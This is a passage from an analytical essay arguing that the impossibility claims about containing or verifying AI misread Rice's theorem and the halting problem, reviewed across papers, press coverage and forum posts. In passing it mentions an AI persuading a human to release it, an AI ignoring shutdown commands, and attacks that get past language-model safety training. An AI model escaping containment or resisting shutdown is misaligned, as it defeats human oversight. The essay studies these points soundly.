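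CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. It answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't. The problems people care about are not arbitrary, and a clever system would choose subroutines likely to finish and help with its task. CSER adds that people can also execute any program with pencil and paper, but this hardly makes their behaviour unpredictable in principle.

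This answer concedes more than it needs to. Many AI systems now write and run code, so a ban on arbitrary subroutines would rule out a common and useful design. But the interpreter with a list of permitted addresses can run any subroutine and still has a provable limit on what it does. Another of CSER's examples supports this better. Researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented, and operating systems run programs that their designers have never seen.

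CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true of programs whose behavior ZFC can't settle, although nobody knows how common those are, but it isn't true of programs that are merely very hard to predict. Researchers came across the Antihydra, for example, while working through a list of small machines; nobody designed it to be difficult. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

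Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control a superintelligence, yet recognizes how limited the theorem is. The paper reproduces the proof of Theorem 1 in a section on why containment would fail, but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". Yampolskiy also accepts that some AI, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, can be verified completely. The paper's case for pessimism about much more capable systems therefore has to rest on its other arguments, such as the difficulty of specifying human values.

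### Are intelligence and containment semantic properties?

Alfonseca and colleagues' second claim does use Rice's theorem directly. They argue that "display superintelligence" is a non-trivial property, so whether a machine has it is undecidable, and we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that intelligence is a semantic property. If ChatGPT gave exactly the same answers but took a year over each one, it would compute the same function, yet people would probably consider it less intelligent. If intelligence requires answers within some time limit, it cannot be semantic, because adding enough delay to an intelligent program would break the limit without changing the function it computes. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not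 settle whether intelligence is decidable.

Fox makes a similar argument about containment, defining a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information. One program could write a secret to its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and return a harmless answer. A second program could return the same answer without writing the secret. The two compute the same function, but only the second is contained, so containment in this sense is not semantic either. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because an AI might persuade a human to release it. That is a good reason to worry about containment, but it isn't evidence for undecidability, which concerns whether an algorithm can correctly determine, for every machine, whether it is contained.

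These are good objections to applying Rice's theorem, but they do not overturn Theorem 1, which Alfonseca and colleagues prove directly from the halting problem. Their proof needs only a safe way to run $T$ and a harmful act to perform afterwards. If there is a way to run any program without exposing a secret, the same construction works for Fox's definition by running $T$ that way and then publishing a secret.

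Intelligence is probably undecidable too, even with a time limit. Given any program $q$ and input $x$, we can add a check to an intelligent program. On an input of length $n$, the new program runs $q$ on $x$ for $n$ steps, returns nonsense if $q$ has halted by then, and otherwise answers as before. The check takes little time. If $q$ never halts on $x$, the new program remains intelligent. If $q$ does halt, the new program returns nonsense on every sufficiently long input. An algorithm that recognised intelligence could therefore solve the halting problem, as long as the definition of intelligence allows a slight delay and excludes programs that return nonsense on all long inputs.

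Fox correctly explains that Rice's theorem rules out deciding *every* function, not any particular one. But one of Fox's proofs changes the order of the quantifiers. To show that a property can be undecidable without being semantic, Fox considers machines that have $n$ states and halt on every input. Fox assumes that for each $n$ some algorithm recognises these machines, and then uses a single algorithm that works for every $n$. The assumption doesn't guarantee a single algorithm, because with a fixed set of tape symbols each $n$ has its own table of answers, as in the Busy Beaver problem.

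Fox's conclusion is still true, and a small change to the example proves it. The property of halting on every input and having an even number of states is not semantic, because adding an unused state changes the number of states without changing the function. It is undecidable, because an algorithm for it could be used to determine whether any machine halts on every input, by first adding an unused state if the machine has an odd number of them.

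### From the theorem to the headlines

The claim's wording changes several times between the proof and the press release. The first five rows of this table come from the 2021 journal article and the last three from the press release.

| Place | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Theorem 1 | "for every possible program R and input D" | all pairs of a program and an input |
| After the proof | "an arbitrary program R and input D" | all pairs, in the mathematical sense of "arbitrary" |
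| Before Corollary 3 | "whether a superintelligent machine R will harm humans" | easily read as one machine |
| After Corollary 3 | "no single algorithm can find a solution for an arbitrary instance" | all instances |
| Abstract | "total containment is, in principle, impossible" | any superintelligence, given the assumption |
| Near the end of the release | "no single algorithm can find a solution for determining whether an AI" would do harm | all AIs or one AI, depending on the reader |
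| Opening of the release | "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI" | any superintelligence |
| Headline of the release | "We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines" | every superintelligent machine |

The claim first changes from "every program" to a single machine just before Corollary 3, where Assumption 2 is supposed to justify the change. In the press release, "an arbitrary instance" becomes "an AI". The release keeps the phrase "no single algorithm", so a careful reader could still recover the theorem, but it has already stated that control is impossible. It also omits the assumption about universal machines and the harmful operation.

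The verb also changes, from *deciding* whether a program will do harm in the theorem, to *containing* a superintelligence in the abstract, to *controlling* one in the press release. People can often control something they cannot predict, for example by removing its ability to perform a dangerous act.

The 2021 article is more careful than the preprint in some places. It adds the sentence about "an arbitrary instance", and its abstract has "total containment" where Alfonseca and colleagues had written "such containment" in 2016. But the title stayed the same, and the end of the abstract became stronger, with the description of simulating the machine changed from "theoretically (and practically) infeasible" to "impossible".

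Press coverage mixed the two claims in the same way. In its report on the preprint, the technology site Motherboard said that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to contain. It then observed that being unable to predict one algorithm with another doesn't prevent people from making an algorithm behave properly in the first place. Manuel Alfonseca, the lead author, was not convinced, and told the site that it would not be feasible to make sure such an AI "won't ever cause harm to humans". His claim is about one machine on every input, and Theorem 1 does not establish it.

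In January 2021, TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* reported that "no single algorithm" could calculate whether an AI would harm the world and that algorithms could not control a superintelligent AI. The headline used the second claim, although only the first is a loose version of the theorem.

Alfonseca gave a narrower account to another outlet that month. Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) answers its title question "No", but quotes him as saying of a superintelligence, "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all." He also asked whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances. If "cases" means the programs and inputs that a single control algorithm would have to judge, his statement is close to Theorem 1. It leaves open whether people could control a particular superintelligent machine.

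## Where does the misreading appear in forums and popular writing?

People have cited Rice's theorem against provably safe AI for more than a decade in forum posts, podcasts and newsletters. The examples here don't show how common the error is. In the comments on *The Essentialism of Lesswrong*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, someone called the theorem "one of the most abused impossibility theorems". milanrosko, who wrote the post, replied that it isn't abused outside LessWrong, but neither of them gave figures.

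### "Turing-complete or provable"

In an online exchange in the early 2010s, the AI researcher Mark Waser told Yudkowsky that, because of Rice's theorem, "you CANNOT prove your design correct". Waser also held that a system is either Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, or provable. The first claim goes from all programs to one design. A short program in a Turing-complete language refutes the second:

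```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + 2*i - 1
return total
```

A language with `while` loops and whole numbers of any size is Turing-complete. This program adds up the first $n$ odd numbers, and we can prove that it returns $n^2$ for every whole number $n$:

1. Before the first pass through the loop, `i` and `total` are both 0, so `total` is the square of `i`.
2. Suppose that `total` is $k^2$ when `i` is $k$. The next pass raises `i` to $k+1$ and adds $2(k+1)-1 = 2k+1$ to `total`, which becomes $k^2+2k+1 = (k+1)^2$. So `total` is still the square of `i`.
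3. Since `i` goes up by 1 on each pass, the loop ends when `i` reaches $n$, and `total` is then $n^2$.

The six-instruction interpreter is a Turing-complete system that provably never sends a packet. It therefore counts against Waser's claim even if the claim was only about Turing-complete systems, which would exclude this program because only its language is Turing-complete.

A claim close to Waser's is true. Some programs in any Turing-complete language run forever, so such a language can't guarantee that all its programs halt. Languages that guarantee this, such as Coq, must leave out some programs that would have halted. Designers therefore must choose between a language that can express everything and one with a guarantee for every program, but choosing the first doesn't stop them from proving things about a particular program they write in it.

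Yudkowsky correctly concluded that Rice's theorem doesn't stop designers from proving things about a design they have chosen. But he paraphrased the theorem loosely, as a claim about processes generated randomly or by an adversary.

The part about an adversary is nearly right, but the adversary has to know the checker before choosing the program. Suppose one player names a checker, the adversary names a program, and the adversary wins if the checker fails on it. If the adversary moves second, Rice's theorem guarantees a winning move. If the adversary moves first, the other player can always win, because either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right about that program.

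The part about randomness is wrong. Suppose a random process produces program texts, each with a fixed probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so for any small number $\varepsilon$, some finite list of texts has total probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A checker that stores the correct answers for that list fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out a checker that is almost always right about random programs, although it may be impossible for anyone to find the answers to store.

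In another forum discussion, a writer made a similar mistake, taking the theorem to mean that the only way to be certain what most algorithms will do is to run them. A commenter with a PhD in programming languages replied that the theorem doesn't establish anything about most programs. It guarantees only that each checker fails on some program, and we don't get to choose which one. The commenter's example was Crumbs, a real mouse that had walked into a humane trap. Even if we treat the mouse's brain as a program, we have no reason to think it is one on which a given checker fails. People also want to know what a mouse will do today, not over an infinite future, and a question with a deadline is decidable. The writer deleted every mention of Rice's theorem from the post.

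### Agents that read each other's code

The LessWrong question *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* arose from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. The questioner asks whether Rice's theorem prevents this kind of blackmail by making it impossible for one agent to determine the decision theory (the rule for choosing actions) of another agent, B. The questioner is right that no agent can do this "reliably against arbitrary B", but wrong to extend this limit to an agent's own code.

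A blackmailer may only need to know whether the target will give in to one particular threat before some deadline, not what the target's decision theory is. If it has the target's code, it can run that code with the threat as input until the deadline. This may fail if the target is simulating the blackmailer at the same time, because each simulation then contains another and neither may finish in time.

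Clones are the easiest case, although the questioner says that the problem remains even for them. Two copies of a program that uses no randomness give the same output on the same input. So an agent that knows the other agent's code is identical to its own can be sure that they will act alike in the same situation, without analysing the code further. Anyone can check whether two programs have identical text, even though no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

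No agent can analyse every other agent. As in the game with the checker, a target that knows how the blackmailer analyses code may be able to rewrite itself so that the analysis fails. Agents that want others to trust them can instead use code that is easy to check.

Most of the answers on LessWrong are correct. The first says that the theorem "doesn’t stop you from proving the same for specific programs". Another answerer, who co-wrote CSER's response to the containment paper, links to that response and objects that the questioner's reasoning "proves too much", since it would mean that nobody could show anything about any program. CSER published the response in February 2021, so that answer must date from then or later.

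Another answer rejects the theorem itself, claiming that Turing's halting proof restricts the solver so that it can never solve paradoxes. But the proof assumes only that the solver is always right.

### From "no universal method" to "no safe system"

Two 2025 posts on a forum for effective altruists make the same mistake. In the shorter one, the writer correctly explains that no universal method can answer questions about program behaviour in all cases. But the writer then treats the question of whether one highly capable system is safe as equivalent to the question about programs in general, and wrongly concludes that a fully general AI can't be proved safe in every situation. The theorem does imply that no single method can judge the safety of every general AI.

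The writer accepts that proofs are possible for restricted systems if people can model the system and its surroundings. This condition is sensible, but it applies to every proof about the physical world, including one about a bridge. The writer is also right that quantum computers would not help, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though often extremely slowly.

One commenter asked whether the argument would also make it impossible to prove a programmable calculator safe. Another replied that one can prove a particular calculator safe, but not every possible one. The second commenter added that if nobody can prove anything about a design, it may be a mess, and that deep neural networks are a mess by definition. This is a better reason for pessimism than Rice's theorem because it is about how people build AI systems.

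In the longer post, the writer infers from the absence of a universal algorithm that provable safety for general-purpose AI is computationally impossible. One work cited in support is the preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract says that people can construct AIs with proofs of alignment. The writer also claims that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. A filter that replaces the word OPEN with 0 is a counterexample, since it is far simpler than most of the programs it could make safe. The writer ends by recommending several layers of defence and formally verifiable components. Both are reasonable, and neither depends on safety proofs being impossible for whole systems.

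milanrosko makes a more careful argument in another LessWrong comment. It states Rice's theorem correctly and then says that the real difficulty is to "justify a uniform claim about one program over an open-ended environment". This puts the quantifiers in the right place, with one program and many situations. milanrosko adds that anyone who restricts the class of programs without also defining the environment and the key properties has only moved the self-referential problem elsewhere. But a missing definition is a different problem. Until someone defines the environment and the property, there is no precise statement to prove or to call undecidable. Once they have, a claim about one program in infinitely many situations can have a short proof, as the one about the interpreter does.

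### "Even 10% aligned over even 10 minutes"

The philosopher Forrest Landry discussed Rice's theorem in two podcast episodes released on March 23 and April 4, 2023. The published transcripts are unrevised, so individual words may be unreliable, but the argument is clear.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry imagines receiving a message from an alien civilization and asks whether it is safe to read. He correctly says that no method works for an "arbitrary message", but soon concludes that predicting what an AI system will do is impossible "even in principle". Rutt takes this to mean that no algorithm could determine whether "an AI" is aligned with humanity, and Landry agrees.

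Landry then lists what safety would require: knowing the system's inputs, modelling the system, predicting its outputs, judging whether they are safe, and blocking the unsafe ones. He says that each is not always possible, and then says that all of them are missing. But a requirement that can't always be met may still be met for the system in question. A filter can also block a forbidden output that no one predicted.

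Landry goes on to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is guaranteed to be misaligned. He has other arguments for this, including one about competition and evolution, but Rice's theorem can't support it. If every AGI were misaligned, an algorithm that always answered "no" would be right about all of them, so the question of which ones are aligned would be decidable.

In the second episode, Rutt suggests that the theorem rules out only complete certainty. Landry replies that the limit is much stronger, and that in the general case we can't establish that a system will be "even 10% aligned over even 10 minutes" (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 183*).

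He is right that accepting a rough answer makes the general problem no easier. The earlier program, which runs $q$ on $x$ and then returns OPEN whatever its own input, opens the valve on 100% of inputs if $q$ halts on $x$ and on 0% otherwise. An algorithm that could estimate this percentage to within 40 points for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

That argument puts no limit on how long the program may run, so it doesn't apply when the limit is ten minutes. In that time a computer carries out finitely many steps and can receive only finitely many different typed inputs. The question is therefore decidable, because an algorithm could in principle try every input. There are far too many to try in practice, since someone typing five characters a second, with 100 characters to choose from, could enter $100^{3000}$, or $10^{6000}$, different texts.

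Rutt objects that engineers can't guarantee a bridge will stand either, and only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Landry answers that engineers have models that predict how a bridge will behave, whereas we don't have even an approximate model of how AI systems will behave. It is fair to say that nobody has a model of a large neural network as good as an engineer's model of a bridge. But we know this from studying neural networks, not from Rice's theorem, which would be just as true if we understood them perfectly.

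Rutt then proposes sending a language model a million test prompts. Suppose that the prompts are a random sample of those the model will meet in use, and that it fails on none of them. If its true failure rate were three in a million, the chance of this would be

$$(1 - 0.000003)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05,$$

so we could be about 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than that. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the test concerns one model and a sample of its behaviour.

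Landry basically agrees, but points out that people publish what a model writes and developers train later models on it. Future prompts and models may therefore differ from those tested in ways nobody thought to measure. This is a serious objection to relying on test results, but it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

### Predicting violence and preventing it

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a Substack essay, gives a valid proof but draws a conclusion that the proof does not support. The author imagines an oracle that can determine whether any given language model, on any given input, will ever output a sentence advocating violence. The proof that no such oracle exists works like the one for the valve. It uses a simple language model that outputs a harmless sentence describing each step of a Turing machine $T$, then outputs a sentence advocating violence if $T$ halts.

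The author then calls it a mathematical fact that "preventing LLMs [large language models] from outputting sentences that advocate violence" is impossible. But preventing such output doesn't require predicting whether the model will produce it. A filter like the one for the word OPEN could replace each violent sentence with a harmless one before anyone reads it. With this filter, the essay's own model would never advocate violence, whether or not $T$ halts.

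Nobody has a filter that recognises every violent sentence. People disagree about what counts as advocating violence, and a model could spread a violent message over several innocent-looking sentences or put it in code. In July 2023 the author added a link to research on attacks that get past the safety training of language models. That research is better evidence that real systems will sometimes break their rules, because the researchers tested real models.

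The essay gives sensible practical advice. Its author warns against "a glib reading of Rice’s theorem" that would lead people to give up, and says that reducing the risk of bad behaviour is profoundly worthwhile. The proof shows that no oracle can predict such behaviour for every model and input. The author claims more than this, but the advice would be just as good without the stronger claim.

### Titles and short summaries

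Some summaries state the theorem loosely in one sentence and exactly in another. Hendrickson's LessWrong introduction, *Rice's Theorem*, begins by saying that you can't "in general figure out anything" about what a program outputs by looking at it. A reader who doesn't notice that "in general" limits the claim will come away with the misreading. The introduction then gives a more exact version, about a single program that would have to judge other programs.

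The University of Basel's *Rice's Theorem* (2024), a set of lecture slides, informally summarizes the theorem as the claim that every non-trivial question about what "a given Turing machine" computes is undecidable. Computer scientists will understand "given" to mean that the machine is the problem's input and could be any machine. Other readers may take it to mean one particular machine chosen in advance, which would make the summary false. The formal statement follows on the next slide.

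ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* correctly states that "no general algorithm" can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt. Its headline turns this into a claim about alignment itself, as headlines about the containment paper did in 2021.

One author shared a paper on a forum under a title that called the alignment problem uncomputable. A commenter pointed out that people can still construct a program and prove whether it halts. The author agreed that the paper had only shown *testing* for alignment to be uncomputable, and considered putting the word "test" in the title. The author also hoped that such proofs would persuade regulators to ignore developers who claim they can detect whether an opaque system is aligned. Ignoring a developer would be justified if it claimed to have a test that is always right about every system. If the claim is only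 about the developer's own model, the regulator has to look at the evidence for it.

The same commenter started to write that nobody would try to build an aligned agent by generating programs at random and checking each one, but on reflection thought that many people were doing more or less that. The comparison is partly right. Training is far from random, but developers do search an enormous number of possible networks and then test the result, usually without planning for a proof. Even so, they need only one network that passes a sound check, not a checker that is right about every network.

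## How do recent research papers state the limit?

Researchers who use Rice's theorem usually get the quantifiers right in the proof, because the proof would fail otherwise. Mistakes tend to appear in the abstract, title or conclusion, where a theorem about all programs becomes a sentence about "an AI system". Papers since 2024 vary a lot in how closely these sentences match the theorem.

### Building aligned systems from proven parts

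In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that people have already written a *judge*, a program that looks at an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. They prove that no program can determine, for an arbitrary AI, whether the judge would approve everything the AI does. This follows directly from Rice's theorem. "The keyword here is arbitrary", they write, and people can still construct an AI that is provably aligned. Neither this paper nor its 2024 preprint supports the claim that provable safety is impossible, though a forum writer cited the preprint for it.

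Their method starts with a finite set of models that provably satisfy the judge and a finite set of operations that provably preserve this, so any model built from them also satisfies the judge. Suppose the judge approves a number only if it lies between 0 and 1. A network that scores how likely a picture is to show a cat may return 1.3, but clipping the score, so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below 0 becomes 0, guarantees approval. The average or product of two numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1. One can therefore average and multiply clipped networks any number of times, and the steps used to build the combination prove that it satisfies the judge. Adding two scores is not permitted, because the sum can exceed 1, as 0.8 + 0.7 does.

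Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. The filter works for any model that always finishes, but if the model runs forever, the judge never receives an output to check. A language model could in principle produce text forever, so developers cap the length of its output. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a further cap, so Melo and colleagues want a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

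They also suggest forcing the system to halt by giving it an objective with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. This is weaker than a counter outside the model, which doesn't depend on the model's objective. The problem they set out to solve is that a system may not pursue the objective people gave it, and such a system may ignore the penalty too.

Melo and colleagues overstate what halting achieves when they write that making it decidable also makes alignment decidable. As the valve example showed, a question about all inputs can be undecidable even if every program halts, because a program can run longer on larger inputs. Their worked case avoids this by fixing the input length at $L$ bits, which leaves $2^L$ inputs to check. A single limit of $T$ steps for all inputs also works, since a program can read at most $T$ symbols in that time. The counter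 they recommend therefore makes the question decidable, but a guarantee that the system always halts would not. The preprint's title only mentioned "machines that halt", whereas the journal title presents them as resolving the undecidability.

Their final remarks also mention "many AIs that cannot be proven to be aligned or not", without naming the theory the proofs would use. For any given sound theory that includes basic arithmetic, there are infinitely many such programs, but every program can be proven aligned or not aligned in some sound theory.

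### Losing the word "arbitrary"

thesythesis.ai, in *The Impossible Guarantee*, retold the journal article for readers of DEV Community, a site for programmers. According to the subtitle, the article proved that "verifying AI alignment is mathematically impossible". The middle of the post is more accurate. It limits the result to "an arbitrary AI system" and mentions building from provably correct parts. But the ending drops the limit again, and simply denies that anyone can verify semantic properties. The post also names the wrong author.

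The post recommends that companies check what an agent has permission to do, because a computer can look up whether the agent may read someone's email. This is good advice, but it contradicts the post's ending, because checking permissions can verify a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. If every route to the email goes through a permission check that refuses the agent, the agent never reads the email, whatever its code does.

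In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) proposes a similar design and describes it more carefully. Programs can run any computation, but they can act on the world only by submitting requests in a fixed format. A separate component grants or refuses each request. McCann reports computer-checked proofs about this design. It resembles the interpreter that can contact only the addresses on a list, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the component checks requests and doesn't have to predict what programs will do.

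McCann's account of the theorem is less reliable. McCann correctly says that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the program's actions comply with a policy, but then applies this to virtually every AI system in use, on the grounds that languages such as Python and JavaScript are Turing-complete. That is fair if an agent can submit any Python program for approval, because the checker then faces all programs. But it is not a reason to think that one particular agent written in Python is unverifiable. McCann also infers that no content filter can judge arbitrary outputs, but Rice's theorem does not apply to an output, which is a finite text and not a program. McCann later gives a better argument, that nobody can state exactly what counts as harmful in ordinary language.

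### The sorting algorithm

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) opens with a question about a single system: "Could we, even in principle, know that an AI system is aligned?" Agarwal answers no, if alignment means behaving correctly on an unbounded range of inputs. Agarwal explains what knowing would involve by contrasting proof with testing. We accept a sorting algorithm because someone can prove that it sorts every list, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

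This example is evidence against Agarwal's conclusion. "Puts every list in order" is a non-trivial semantic property that covers infinitely many inputs, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program sorts.

Yet insertion sort has a short correctness proof. The algorithm takes the items one at a time and puts each just before the first larger item among those already placed, or at the end if there is none. A single item is in order. If the first $k$ items are in order, then the first $k+1$ are in order after the next one goes in. So the whole list ends up in order, however long it is.

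Rice's theorem applies equally to sorting and alignment, so it can't explain why alignment is harder to prove. More likely reasons are that alignment has no exact definition and that nobody designs large neural networks with a proof in mind.

Agarwal's theorems concern procedures that take a system and return "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal argues that such a procedure can be any two of sound, complete and *tractable*, but not all three. Tractable means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The part that uses Rice's theorem concerns deciding a property "for every system simultaneously", which is the right order of quantifiers. But near the end Agarwal refers to "a certificate that the results above show cannot exist". The argument rules out only a fast procedure that certifies all the aligned systems and no others, so a single aligned system can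 still have a certificate. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also uses the singular when discussing whether an algorithm can certify "a highly expressive AGI".

A regulator can handle whatever companies submit by requiring a proof with each system and rejecting any system whose proof is missing, wrong or longer than a set limit. Checking is fast if the limit is, say, the square of the system's size. This procedure answers Agarwal's possible objection that a regulator needs more than a proof about one system. It is sound and tractable, and the proof it accepts for insertion sort would cover every list. It is incomplete because it rejects aligned systems whose developers cannot find a short enough proof.

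### Testing a system and reading it

Agarwal says that sound and tractable certificates cover only a bounded range of inputs, because a fast procedure can try only finitely many, and that "no finite body of evidence" can certify behaviour on an unbounded range. But the proof for insertion sort is a finite body of evidence that certifies the algorithm's behaviour on an unbounded range of inputs.

Agarwal's own example illustrates the difference. A system has one adjustable number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Given an input $x$ between 0 and 1, it returns 1 if $x > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$, which means it returns 1 on at least 95% of inputs. The system with $\theta = 0.04$ is aligned and the one with $\theta = 0.06$ is not, but they differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06, so tests can distinguish them only by including an input in that range.

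Someone who can read $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, so it could make this comparison. But the proof assumes that two systems with the same test results must get the same verdict, so the theorem is about testing. It applies to an outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model, but not to someone who has the model's code and parameters.

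In this example, even a tester can tell the two systems apart with a single test at $x = 0.05$, which gives the right verdict for every $\theta$ except exactly 0.05. To show that any $n$ tests must miss something, Agarwal fixes the tests first and then moves the boundary between aligned and misaligned into a gap between them. Every set of tests therefore has some boundary that it handles badly. In practice, people decide what counts as aligned first and then choose the tests. With a large network they will rarely find one test this informative, and Agarwal is right that good results on the tested inputs guarantee nothing about the others.

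### When NP-hardness replaces undecidability

Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they can take in only a fixed amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision. For these models, Agarwal relies instead on a result by Katz and colleagues (2017) that verifying a common type of neural network is NP-hard.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a network, the question could be whether any input makes it break a rule, and the evidence would be that input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has such a method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

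NP-hardness is a weaker limit than undecidability, but it is just as easy to misread. Let $V$ stand for a verification algorithm, $k$ for a polynomial and $|p|$ for the size of network $p$. If P ≠ NP, then

$$\forall V\ \forall k\ \exists p\ \ \big(V \text{ is wrong about } p \text{ or needs more than } k(|p|) \text{ steps}\big).$$

This describes how the required computation grows over a family of networks. A single network has no growth rate, and some very large ones are easy to verify. For example, if the last layer of a network with a billion neurons multiplies its inputs by 0 and adds 0.9, that is enough to prove that the network always returns 0.9.

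In a more realistic case, Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal then checked this property with interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method. It tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, so its estimates get looser as the range of inputs widens. The method confirmed the property on regions covering up to 49% of the input square but failed on those covering 64% or more. For the full square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

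Agarwal presents this as confirming the theory, but it tells us more about the method than about the network. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and between the lines the output is a linear formula. The lowest output must therefore occur where two lines cross, where a line meets the edge of the square, or at one of the square's corners. There are at most

$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} + 2 \times 32 + 4 = 564$$

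such points. Calculating the output exactly at each one would settle whether the network ever goes below 0.5, and a computer could do this almost instantly. Agarwal does acknowledge that exact methods are practical for moderate-sized components. No one can list the corresponding points for a large language model, since their number can grow exponentially, but the limit in that case comes from the particular network and the available methods.

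Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, moves more openly from a claim about a family to a claim about its members. Yao argues that verifying safety is *coNP-complete*. Roughly, this means that a computer can quickly check the evidence for an "unsafe" answer, and that a fast method for deciding safety would again give a fast method for every problem in NP. Yao concludes from this, in a plain-language summary, that a safety check for powerful AI "could exceed the age of the universe".

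Checking a system by trying every 89-bit input would take almost 20 billion years at a billion inputs a second. But a program that ignores its input can be checked without such a search, however long the input is. Yao measures how expressive an AI architecture is by the number of inputs on which it can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers. An architecture that can produce any pattern can also produce "no" every time, so the most expressive architectures include some systems that are very easy to check. The useful systems may all be hard to check, but coNP-completeness does not establish that.

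A limit similar to the one for formal theories applies to proofs here too. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, then for every proof system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, there are safe networks whose shortest safety proofs are extremely long relative to the size of the network. These networks can differ between proof systems, and many other networks have short proofs.

Buono (2026) argues in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, a complexity theory paper, that Rice's theorem can block even a proof about a single program when the proof would have consequences for many other programs. However, such a proof is not an algorithm that classifies every program.

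### Two kinds of worst case

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal and Yao as evidence that verification faces computational limits. Großmann adds, as Yao's summary does not, that these are worst-case results. They limit the prospect of a general procedure, but a restricted system or a particular alignment property may still be easy to check.

That is correct, and Großmann could have made a stronger claim. The results do not show that any particular system, restricted or not, is hard to verify. For example, the six-instruction interpreter can run any computation, yet a short proof shows that it never sends a packet.

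Großmann also defends using worst-case results, arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This argument confuses two kinds of worst case. A safety guarantee for one system has to cover the worst *input* that system might receive, while NP-hardness is about the worst *system* that a verifier might receive. For example, a proof that insertion sort works has to cover every list, but it doesn't have to cover other sorting programs.

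Großmann's other arguments are stronger. One is that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Another is that training rewards an imperfect substitute for what people want. A third is that systems that each behave well can produce bad results together. These are reasons to doubt that anyone will soon guarantee the safety of a general-purpose AI, and they would hold even if every network could be verified quickly.

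### "Impossible to contain"

In the 2024 paper *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider draws a much broader conclusion. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI will do and to make it meet safety requirements in every situation. According to the abstract, results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment".

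One of the arguments concerns the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Haider infers that absolute containment is theoretically impossible. But a paradoxical order shows only that an AI can't follow every order someone could write down. Containment requires orders like "Never open the valve", which is not paradoxical.

Haider also uses Löb's theorem, correctly explaining that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, and concludes from it that complete verification of a system's safety is logically unachievable. That extends a limit on what one theory can prove about itself to what any theory can prove about any program. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and both can prove that insertion sort is correct.

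In the same section, Haider quotes a remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of "truly unexpected behaviour". A chess program is a counterexample. Its moves can surprise its programmers, but if it always picks from a list of legal moves, it provably never makes an illegal one.

Haider then repeats the argument of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, including the step from all programs to one machine, and concludes that formal verification cannot guarantee "absolute correctness". Formal verification can guarantee that a program meets an exact specification if the hardware runs the program as written. Haider's other arguments are that moral rules are hard to state exactly and that an AI may ignore a shutdown command if its reward gives it no reason to comply. Neither depends on computability theory, and both better support the monitoring and human oversight that the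 paper recommends.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) makes an equally strong claim, that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" and model behaviour is "inherently unpredictable due to its equivalence to the Halting Problem". Predicting one model on every input could be as hard as the halting problem if the model had unlimited memory and ran any program it received. But the six-instruction interpreter also has unlimited memory and runs any program it receives, and there is still a proof that it is safe.

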